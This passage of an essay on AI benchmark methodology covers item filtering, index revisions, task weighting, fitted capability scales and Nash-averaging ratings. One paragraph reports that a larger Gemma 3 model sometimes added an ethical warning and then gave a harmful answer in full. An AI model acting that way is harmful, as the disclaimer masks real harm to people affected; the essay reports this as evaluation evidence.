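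A question with a short exact answer passed the filter only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. This allowance is sensible, because if six models guess at random among five options, there is about a 74% chance that at least one will be right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to two rounds of expert review. The public benchmark contains 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private.

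When every model fails a question, p(1−p) is 0, so the question does not separate those models. The filter relies on better models later solving some of the questions and not others. On the finished benchmark, the four main models used in the filter scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. They scored above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

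The questions separated models more widely as models improved. Akhtar and colleagues later found an 11.4-point gap between first and fifth place, more than twice the range of scores among those four models.

This kind of filter is unfair to the models used in it. Suppose models A and B can each solve 20% of the candidate questions, but mostly different ones. If the organisers remove every question that A solves, A will score close to zero while B still scores nearly 20%. The effect is smaller when both models solve the same questions, as real models often do. It may still explain part of o3-mini's early lead. On the questions without images, o3-mini, which was not used in the filter, scored 13.4%, while o1, the best model that was used, scored 7.8%.

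The filter also lets in questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

### Keeping items according to their results

If many models have already taken a benchmark, an evaluator can use their results to decide which items to keep. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, using 11 models from four families, each containing the same kind of model in two or three sizes.

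They kept items that contributed a lot to the spread of scores and had few inversions. An inversion occurs when a larger model fails an item that a smaller model from the same family passes. The inversion score is exp(−12r), where r is the share of within-family comparisons that are inversions, and the cut-off is 0.15. The four families give ten comparisons per item. If the formula applies to single items as it does to whole benchmarks, an item meets the cut-off with one inversion (0.30) but not with two (0.09).

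The two criteria together kept about 35% of the items. The table compares the result with other ways of choosing items.

| Items kept | Rank agreement with all items | Stability | Discriminability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All items | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random selection | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Medium difficulty | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| High spread only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Few inversions only | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
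| High spread and few inversions | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, so 0.93 means about 3.5% of model pairs changed order. Stability is the average τ between rankings from repeated random samples of the items. Discriminability is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs more than two points apart. Dividing by the mean gives a hard test a higher value than an easy one with the same spread.

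Random selection preserved the ranking almost as well as the researchers' method, so the method's benefit is in the other two columns. Choosing items for spread alone raised discriminability but made the rankings less stable than those from the full benchmarks, so evaluators who want reliable rankings should not select items this way.

The inversion filter improved stability, but partly by construction, because removing the items on which small models beat large ones makes the large models win more consistently on the remaining items. At the study's strictest cut-off, which allows no inversions under the formula, stability reached a perfect 1.00.

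The filter also rests on the assumption that a larger model should do better on every item, which isn't always true. On the safety test in SSP-Bench, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family gave safe responses to 93.8% of harmful prompts, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so for 85.5%. Deniz and colleagues found that the larger model sometimes added an ethical warning and then gave the harmful answer in full. An inversion filter would tend to remove the prompts that exposed this problem.

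Selection also changes what the scores mean. The largest Qwen3 model averaged 69.1% on the full benchmarks and 92.3% on the selected items, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model fell from 32.6% to 18.8%. The gap between them doubled, from 36.5 to 73.5 points. The selected items may be fine for ranking models, but 92.3% would mislead a buyer who took it as the share of such problems the model can solve.

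Qian and colleagues also checked three models they had not used to choose the items. These moved by about one place on average in a ranking of 14. This is encouraging, but the three share their architecture with one of the four original families, so the check provides little evidence about unfamiliar models.

### When a filtered benchmark meets new models

Claw-Eval-Live, a benchmark of office and computer work for AI agents, shows how tasks filtered to separate models can fail to do so after release. Its tasks include reconciling a shop's monthly accounts and repairing a broken set of files. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Claw-Eval-Live*, 2026) started from the 500 most popular add-on skills in a public catalogue for agents and developed 157 workable tasks. They ran these with a set of pilot models, then used an optimisation program to choose 105 for release.

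The program excluded items that every pilot model passed or every pilot model failed. It had to include at least one item from each of the narrowest categories of work. Within these limits, it selected the items that best preserved a chosen ranking of the top pilot models.

Even so, when 13 models took the released benchmark, all passed the same 19 items and all failed another 27. These 46 items, 44% of the total, did not separate any of the models. The best model passed 70 of the 105 items and the worst passed 46, a gap of 23 percentage points. On the other 59 items, the same two models passed 51 and 27, a gap of 41 points.

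Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to a more lenient pass rule in the pilot and to the need to cover every category. The lenient rule can explain the 27 items that no model passed, because some pilot models may have passed them under it, but not the 19 that every model passed, because a model that meets the stricter standard would also meet the lenient one. Either some pilot models were weaker than the final 13, or their results varied between runs.

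The selection formula may have contributed too. It counts a pair of models as correctly ordered if the higher-ranked one scores at least as well as the other, so a tie counts as a success. An item on which all the top pilot models tie therefore gets the highest possible value, even though it doesn't help rank them, and it isn't excluded as long as one weaker pilot model gets a different result.

Partial credit can recover some of the lost separation. Each item has a completion score from 0 to 1, and a model passes at 0.80. Two models with scores of 0.30 and 0.75 both fail, but the second gets much further. MiMo V2 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 56 items, but their average completion scores were 76.9, 76.2 and 74.0 out of 100.

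Replacing all 46 items would increase separation but also remove useful information. Many of the easiest items involve repairing files or using a command line, and every model passed at least 72% of the items in those categories. No model passed any item in the management category. A company that wants to automate management work needs to know this, even though it doesn't help the company choose between models.

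## How combined indexes drop and weight tasks by separation

An index combines results from many benchmarks, which serve as its tasks, into one number per model. In a weighted average, the gap between two models is the sum of their score differences on each task, each multiplied by that task's weight. A task on which the leading models score almost the same therefore does little to order them, whatever its weight. Index publishers can favour tasks that separate the models by dropping the others, weighting tasks by the spread of their scores, or fitting a statistical model in which separating tasks count for more.

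Removing a task can change the models' ranking even if their scores on it differ only slightly. In the invented example from the first section, both models score above 90 on email, so email would be the first candidate for removal. With email included, A leads the use-weighted average by one point, because its two-point advantage on email applies to 60% of use. Without email, B leads by 68.0 to 67.5 if the other three tasks keep their relative shares of use.

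### Removing saturated tasks

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The company revised the index several times in 2026. VentureBeat reported that the January revision removed three well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and that top models scored 50 or below on the new scale. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently".

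In version 4.2, in early September, Artificial Analysis dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. It added AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents. Version 4.3, later that month, added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

Version 5, in late October, replaced half of the index by weight. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research work. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

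The company also filtered individual items. It cut AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing saturated and published questions and adding some new ones. Scores fell by only 2 points on average. It cut the physics test CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by removing those that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two models solve the 30 removed problems every time, a 9-point gap between them on the full set becomes a 16-point gap on the remaining 40.

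Besides separation, Artificial Analysis wanted tasks closer to real work and more private test sets, which developers cannot train on. Tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% of the weight in June to 60% in version 5. But realism did not decide every change. Version 5 removed GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations and was the largest component in June, possibly because its tasks are public.

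### Why the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run, while proprietary models are available only through their developers' services or partners. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The gap was 12 points, compared with 3 on version 4.3. (Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind.)

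The published scores show how much each new or replaced task contributes to the 12 points.

| Task | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| **These four tasks** | **50%** | | | **about 11 or more** |
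| **All other tasks** | **50%** | | | **about 1 or less** |

On the retained half of the index alone, the two models would differ by at most about 2 points, ignoring rounding. Kimi K3.1 Pro even has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the retained tasks. If the earlier 3-point gap was between the same two models, nearly all of the increase comes from the changed tasks. The announcement doesn't say which models the earlier gap was between, so newer models may account for some of the increase.

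Part of the change comes from a general stretching of the scale. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap doubled from 10 points to 20. Similar stretching would widen a 3-point gap to 4 to 6 points. The rest of the change must come from tasks on which the best open-weight model is especially weak.

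Private test sets may have contributed by removing an advantage some models gained by training on public questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation which publishes its own index, notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. But privacy can't be the whole explanation, because the two largest contributions in the table come from public tests. New public tests may still reduce the advantage from training on test questions, since developers have had less time to train on them.

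The addition of questions with images may matter too. The previous index used only the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis gives models without image input only the text of these questions and still counts all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions in their scores. Some of the gap for these models therefore reflects their lack of image input.

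The June revision is a cleaner test because Artificial Analysis published scores for the same models before and after it. In *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54. On the June version they scored 55 and 43, so the gap grew from 6 points to 12. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from two points behind Kimi K2.6 to one point ahead.

New releases can change the gap just as quickly. By July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis version introduced in June, 4 points behind the leading model. The move from 3 points to 12 in October is therefore not good evidence that open-weight models suddenly fell behind. Version 5 may well measure their weaknesses better, but the earlier and later gaps are not on the same scale.

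### Weighting tasks by spread

An index can also keep every task and calculate the weights from the spread of scores. In the invented example, the gaps between the models are 2, 6, 2 and 30 points, so each task's weight is its gap divided by the total of 40.

| Task | Share of use | Gap | Spread weight | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Email | 60% | 2 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Coding | 25% | 6 | 0.15 | −0.9 |
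| Long documents | 10% | 2 | 0.05 | +0.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 5% | 30 | 0.75 | +22.5 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **40** | **1.00** | **+21.6** |

Model A now scores 0.05 × 96 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 34.8, and model B scores 56.4. B's lead grows from 6 points in the plain average to 21.6, and a task that makes up 5% of use determines almost the entire result.

The lead grows so much because each gap counts twice, once in the weight and once in the difference between the scores. A task's effect on the result is therefore proportional to the square of its gap. The gap on puzzles is five times the gap on coding, so puzzles affect the result 25 times as much.

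Weighting tasks by use as well doesn't necessarily restore the original order. If each task's weight is proportional to its share of use times the gap, B still leads by about 71 to 63.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, uses a more elaborate scheme to help a bank draw up shortlists of models. It covers 288 models and 452 public benchmarks, each assigned to one or more work activities, such as processing information. The weight of a benchmark is

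weight = spread × coverage × recency

- Spread, which Hudson calls discrimination, is the standard deviation of the ten highest scores among models released in the past 12 months.
- Coverage is the share of all models from those 12 months that have a score on the benchmark.
- Recency is higher when the models with scores are newer.

Hudson rescales each factor so that the highest value among current benchmarks is 1. A benchmark with fewer than three recent models gets no weight. Hudson multiplies the factors, so a low value on any of them makes a benchmark nearly irrelevant. For example, a benchmark with a spread of 0.9, coverage of 0.2 and recency of 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054.

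The program then uses the weights to compute Elo ratings. On every benchmark, it compares each pair of models that both have scores, and the higher score wins. The constant K is 32 times the benchmark's weight. Between two equally rated models, a win moves each rating by 16 points on a benchmark with a weight of 1, and by 0.9 points on the benchmark with a weight of 0.054.

This avoids counting the gap twice, because a win by 0.1 points has the same effect as a win by 20. Model A would still lose in the example, because the tasks it wins, email and coding, have a combined spread weight of 0.20, while the tasks B wins, puzzles and long documents, have 0.80.

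Ignoring the margin also creates a problem because a benchmark's weight depends on the whole group's scores, while each result compares only two models. Suppose nine of the top ten models score about 80 on one benchmark and the tenth scores 50, giving a standard deviation of about 9. On another benchmark, the ten scores are spaced two points apart, giving a standard deviation of about 6. The first benchmark gets more weight, even in comparisons among the nine models it barely separates.

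To test the scheme, Hudson compared its rankings with those from equal weights in four areas of banking. The average rank correlation was about 0.91, so weighting by spread kept the broad order. But many comparisons in a pool of 288 models are easy, so the correlation can be high even if the top ranks change. In the IT management ranking, using spread alone instead of the full formula swapped the first two models and moved another by four places.

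Specialised compliance tests have low coverage because few models have results on them, so the formula gives them little weight even when they match a bank's work. Hudson acknowledges this drawback and recommends the ratings only for a first selection, before the bank runs its own tests.

Neither spread nor coverage shows whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) examined this overlap using 51 models and 12 benchmarks of skills that robots need, such as judging where objects are. Two pairs of benchmarks ranked the models almost identically. Merging each pair into one benchmark moved 22 of the 51 models three or more places in the ranking by plain average.

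The program then chose benchmarks one at a time, scoring each candidate by a measure of its spread multiplied by the share of its variance that the benchmarks already chosen could not predict. Where2Place, which tests whether a model can point to free space in an image, had the second-widest spread by this measure. The program skipped it three times because the set already included a similar pointing test.

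The first four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the total value of all 12. That figure comes from the formula used to select them, so it doesn't show that the four would rank models as well as the full set. The formula can also reward noise. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a benchmark may look unique because nothing can predict random variation in its scores.

### Fitting one scale to many benchmarks

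Replacing tasks makes it harder to follow progress over time. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 because only the newest models had version 5 scores. It switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts old and new benchmarks on one fitted scale. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a fitted scale, the Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart.

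The Epoch index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model doesn't need to be tested on all of them. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so models tested on only one of the two can still be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced this approach, which resembles item response theory but treats each whole benchmark as an item.

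As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model is

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A program estimates all of these together from the table of scores. To set the scale, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model must have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to receive a rating.

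A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

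Nobody sets weights in this index, but the formula implies them. Epoch AI assumes that actual scores vary around the expected score with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1−μ)), where σ is the benchmark's own noise level. The earlier calculation for single items, applied to whole benchmarks, then gives an approximate information of

α²μ(1−μ) / (4σ²)

A benchmark therefore has the most influence on a model's rating when its slope is steep, its noise is low and the model scores near 50%. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would provide about seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model with a capability of 145. For a model at 170, the expected scores are about 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, and WeirdML would provide nearly three times as much information as ARC-AGI. A saturated benchmark loses influence on the strongest models' ratings but still helps to rate weaker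 ones.

The fitted model has an advantage over weighting by spread, which gives a benchmark one weight for all models and can't tell real differences from noise. It estimates noise from how well each benchmark's scores fit the common scale. But a benchmark may also fit badly because it tests a skill that the others don't, and the formula would treat that mismatch as noise or give the benchmark a shallow slope. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low ratings despite being very capable in their field.

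### Choosing items for each model

A fitted model can also choose which items a model should answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted this idea from computerised school tests, which give harder questions to pupils who answer well. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every item in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. The procedure for testing another model then has four steps:

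1. Give the model a first item, which is the same for every model.
2. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
3. Give it the unused item with the most information at that ability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has answered a set number of items.

Different models therefore answer different items. Stronger models get harder items, so the percentages of correct answers are not comparable across models, but the estimated abilities are on the same scale. Hofmann and colleagues tested six models at many points during training. They compared the full procedure with two alternatives that used random items, one scored by accuracy and the other by estimated ability.

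| Measure and method | 10 items | 50 items | 500 items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rank error, random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Rank error, random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Rank error, chosen items, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Fluctuation, random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Fluctuation, chosen items, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

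Rank error is how far a model's predicted rank is from its actual rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With 500 items, choosing them by information reduced rank error by only 0.1 compared with random items scored by ability. The choice of items mattered much more for short tests.

Fluctuation measures how much results jump up and down between successive points in training, relative to overall improvement. Choosing the items more than halved fluctuation, even with 500 items. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy no longer rose clearly in the last 30% of one model's training, while the ability estimate from chosen items kept rising.

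The procedure also avoided mislabelled items, which often have low discrimination and therefore provide little information. Its sets of 100 MMLU items contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets.

The number of items can also vary. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Reaching that point took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

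These results come from models in training, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and from benchmarks that are easy for today's leading models. Items that every earlier model failed all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the program can't distinguish the harder ones. This becomes a problem when a new model is stronger than all the models used to estimate the items. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly updating the item estimates with results from newer models.

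## Nash averaging: rating models on tasks chosen against them

The methods in the previous section set each task's influence with a formula or a fitted model. A rating scheme can also get its weights from a game between two imagined players. One picks models, and the other, the task player, picks tasks on which those models do badly. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, the best-known scheme of this kind, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) and tried it on programs that play Atari video games. Other researchers have since applied it to language models.

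### Games and equilibria

A game has players, a list of choices for each player, and payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A player may use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The value of a mixed strategy is its average payoff.

A best response is a strategy with the highest average payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, *Nash without Numbers*, 2026). In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock more often than scissors loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

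### How the game sets the weights

In Nash averaging the payoff is a model's score on a task. Suppose model i scores S_ij on task j, the model player picks model i with probability p_i, and the task player picks task j with probability q_j. The average payoff is then

Σ p_i S_ij q_j

summed over all models and tasks. The model player wants this number to be high and the task player wants it to be low. At the equilibrium, the task player's probabilities become the task weights, and the rating of model i is the weighted average Σ q_j S_ij.

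In the invented example from the first section, both models score lowest on logic puzzles, 20 for A and 50 for B. The task player therefore always picks puzzles, and the model player responds with B. Neither player can do better by switching alone. If the model player switched to A, the payoff would fall from 50 to 20. If the task player switched to another task, the payoff would rise to at least 62, B's score on long documents. Nash averaging therefore rates B at 50 and A at 20, based entirely on puzzles, which make up 5% of use.

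Puzzles get this weight because they are hard, not because they separate the models. If both models scored 20 on puzzles, the weight would stay there and the models would tie. (The next section covers ratings that reward separation itself.)

When a game has several equilibria with different task weights, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the maximum entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly.

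### Clone invariance

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a rating that redundant tasks and models could not sway. This property is clone invariance, and plain averages lack it, as their own example shows:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of first three | Average of all four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
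| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

Adding the near-copy reverses the ranking. Someone could add it on purpose to make C win, or a benchmark designer could add it by accident.

Solving the game for the first three tasks puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. A and C tie at 85.06, just ahead of B at 85. Adding the near-copy doesn't change the ratings, because it gets no weight. If the copy were perfect, it and the original would share the original's weight.

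Copies of models cause a similar problem for Elo ratings. Suppose model A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. All three have the same Elo rating. If a second copy of C is added, A drops by 63 points and B gains 63, though neither has changed. In the version of Nash averaging for direct contests, two players each choose a model. The two copies of C split C's one-third chance of being chosen, and all the models stay tied.

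Balduzzi and colleagues present clone invariance as a general theorem, but it can fail for the lower-ranked models when the task player has several equally good strategies. Suppose one model scores 5 on each of two tasks, a second scores 4 and 0, and a third scores 0 and 4. The model player always picks the first model, so the task player is indifferent between the tasks. The maximum-entropy rule gives each task half the weight, and the two weaker models tie at 2. If the evaluator adds a copy of the first task, each of the three tasks gets a third of the weight, and the weaker models' ratings become 2.7 and 1.3. This can happen with real data when one model leads on every task and the evaluator rescales each task so that its best score is 1, because all the task player's strategies are then equally good against that model.

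Clone invariance also does not protect against a new kind of task. Suppose someone expands the invented example with a poetry task on which A scores 19 and B scores 10. Poetry is now the worst task for both models, so it gets all the weight and A wins by 19 to 10. In the plain average of the five tasks, B would still lead by 58 to 55. If A scored 21 on poetry instead of 19, the task player would mix poetry with puzzles and the models would tie at 20.7. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can jump when the data change slightly.

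### A few tasks decide the rating

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) objects that Nash averaging needs comparable scores, discards most tasks and depends heavily on which models are included.

Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks, but each Atari game has its own points system. With raw scores, all the weight would fall on Skiing, where every program scores below −10,000. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore rescale each game so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1. But rescaling can also change the result. In the invented example, the better model on each task would get 1 and the other 0, whether the gap was 2 points or 30. Each model leads on two tasks, so each of the four tasks would get a quarter of the weight and the models would tie.

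Lanctot and colleagues applied the method, with rescaling, to eight programs and 54 games. They then added scores from humans and from a program that plays at random.

| Game | Weight with 8 players | Weight with 10 players |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assault | 36% | 0% |
| Boxing | 29% | 0% |
| Breakout | 26% | 39% |
| Venture | 9% | 0% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 40% |
| Gopher | 0% | 17% |
| Asterix | 0% | 3% |
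| The other 47 games | 0% | 0% |

Only four games counted each time, and only Breakout counted both times. Part of the change probably comes from the rescaling, because a very weak or very strong new player can change which raw score is set to 0 or 1 in a game. If the payoffs are fixed, adding a player who does worse than some other player at everything can't change the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues promised that weak players would not bias the results, but this is less certain when the scores have to be rescaled.

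Few games receive weight because, except in special cases, both sides of a zero-sum game use the same number of choices at equilibrium. In each of these Atari comparisons, four players tied for first and four games received weight. A benchmark with a thousand tasks and ten models would therefore normally rate the models on at most ten tasks.

Nash averaging also produces ties by design. The model player mixes several models only if they have the same average payoff, so every model in the mix gets the same top rating. When Balduzzi and colleagues rated 20 players on Atari in 2018, the human tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than humans only because the set of games suited programs. The tie proves that no program beat the human on average for some mix of games, but it doesn't show how often programs won across the 54 games.

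Lanctot and colleagues compared 25 models on AgentBench, which tests language models on practical work such as managing databases. Nash averaging gave web shopping 86.5% of the weight, household tasks 13.5% and the other six tasks none. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for first, even though GPT-4 had the best score on seven of the eight tasks, all except web shopping. A buyer choosing between the two models would learn much more from the eight scores than from this tie.

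Their third test compared seven prompts for summarising descriptions of invented tourist destinations. Each of five tasks had three descriptions, and a summary scored higher if it answered more questions about the place in fewer words. One prompt, which asked for simple words, beat every other prompt on a majority of the tasks. Nash averaging put all the weight on two tasks and ranked that prompt last. (The printed ranking omits one of the seven.)

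The evidence for this reversal is thin. The scores were close and came from only 45 questions, so another set of destinations might have produced a different winner. Even the voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues prefer produced different winners. Several ranked the simple-words prompt first, but others ranked first a prompt that asked for only the most important information or one that asked for nearly all the details.

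### The dispute over copies of tasks

Lanctot and colleagues accept that copies of a model should not change a ranking, but they reject the same rule for tasks because an evaluator may repeat a task to show that it matters more. In the invented example, 60% of use is email. An evaluator could reflect this by including twelve email tasks for every puzzle task, but the extra eleven would have no effect under Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method "removes control from the user", who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

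Clone invariance makes it harder for a publisher to rig a plain average by quietly adding near-duplicate tasks. But it also treats deliberate repetition, meant to give important tasks more weight, as accidental. I think evaluators should merge near-duplicates first, then publish a weight for each remaining task. Those weights can still be bad, but readers can see and dispute them. Nash averaging calculates the weights itself, so no one has to justify giving puzzles 100%.

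### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the models by their scores, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. The scores need no rescaling, because the rule never compares a score on one task with a score on another. The user can give a task more votes, and the method never takes votes away from a task.

In the invented example, if tasks get votes in proportion to their use, A wins 85% of the votes, from email and coding, and B wins 15%. If each task gets one vote, A and B tie. The size of the 30-point gap on puzzles doesn't affect either result.

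The main weakness of voting is that it ignores the size of a lead, as Hudson's Elo scheme does, so chance differences can decide a vote. Lanctot and colleagues list this loss of score information as a limitation.

One example of user-set weights uses data from HELM, a Stanford evaluation of language models. Each vote was a ranking of the models on one measure, such as accuracy, toxicity or bias. When all votes counted equally, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first under most of the voting rules. When toxicity counted five times and bias and fairness three times each, YaLM came first under seven of the nine rules. The second ranking could be more useful to someone choosing a model for a children's website.

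The choice of voting rule also matters, because only some rules always rank a Condorcet winner first, meaning a model that beats every other model head to head. There may be no Condorcet winner, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Cycles also occur in Go results that Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed, where one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time.

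Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which also come from solving a zero-sum game. Here both players choose models, and the payoff is the number of tasks on which the first player's model does better minus the number on which the second player's does. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. Otherwise several models share it. Adding copies of a model doesn't affect which models win, but counting a task more than once does. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* by finding a separate set of winners for each prompt, task or group of users. This suits someone who can send different work to different models.

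Voting doesn't remove every difficulty, because under Arrow's theorem no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. *Metritocracy* (2025) cites a similar result for benchmarks by Zhang and Hardt, in which more diverse tasks make the ranking more sensitive to small changes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases that avoid the problem, where the rankings from different measures all fit one shared ordering of the models.

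The best evidence for voting comes from human players rather than language models. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games of the seven-player board game Diplomacy to predict the order of the players in 3,000 others, and repeated this with 50 random splits. A rule that counts how many rivals each player beats head to head predicted better than Elo, while Borda, another common rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking, predicted worse. They couldn't include Nash averaging because the data covered nearly 53,000 players, which made the game it has to solve far too large.

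### An equilibrium based on rankings

Gemp and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the voting proposal, return to using a task player but drop the numerical payoffs. In their context-ordinal Nash equilibrium, each player only has to rank its own choices for every choice the other player might make. If the task player picks Breakout 40% of the time, the ranking of the models on Breakout gets 40% of the votes. A voting rule combines the votes, and the winner is the model player's best response. The task player finds its best response in the same way, and at equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

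Gemp and colleagues tested this on the published Atari results that Lanctot and colleagues had used. When every game had one vote, all nine voting rules had ranked Rainbow, a program from 2017, first among the eight programs. Two of the rules put the human first once the human was added. Gemp and colleagues gave each program one of four grades on each game, based on which quarter of the field its score fell in, and let the task player choose the games. Rainbow was again rated highest, whereas Nash averaging had left it in a four-way tie.

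So a task player doesn't have to produce ties among the leaders. But grades don't show how far apart the programs are within a quarter of the field. Clone invariance also depends on the voting rule, and Borda, which the task player used in a second version of the test, lacks it. The equilibrium is also harder to compute. Ordinary zero-sum games can be solved exactly and efficiently, but a contest between opposed rankings may not be zero-sum once a voting rule turns it into numbers. Gemp and colleagues approximated the equilibrium with a learning procedure. They compared only Atari programs, so it is still unknown whether the method would give a clear winner among today's leading language models.

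## Ratings that reward tasks for telling the top models apart

In Nash averaging, the task player wins when the models score badly. A task that every model fails can therefore receive all the weight, even though it doesn't help anyone choose between them. In 2025, two Google DeepMind teams with members in common proposed making the task player's payoff the gap between two models' scores instead.

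Later simulations show that a task player that looks for low scores can make rankings less accurate. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated eight agents with a known true ranking and 50 tasks whose own rankings departed from it at random, then compared methods for recovering the true ranking from noisy scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, Nash averaging had an average error of 0.124 in finding and ordering the top three agents, compared with 0.009 for Elo. The task player favoured low-scoring tasks, and the rankings on those tasks could be far from the true one.

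This comparison puts Nash averaging at a disadvantage. The simulations define the true ranking as the one that the tasks roughly share, so a scheme that relies on a few tasks will tend to do worse than one that uses them all. The study didn't include a task player rewarded for gaps between models, so it doesn't show whether that change would help.

### The three-player game

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, set up a game in which two players each choose a model and a task player chooses the task. Suppose the first player picks model i, the second picks model k and the task player picks task j. If S_ij is again the score of model i on task j, the payoffs are:

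- first model player: S_ij − S_kj
- second model player: S_kj − S_ij
- task player: |S_ij − S_kj|

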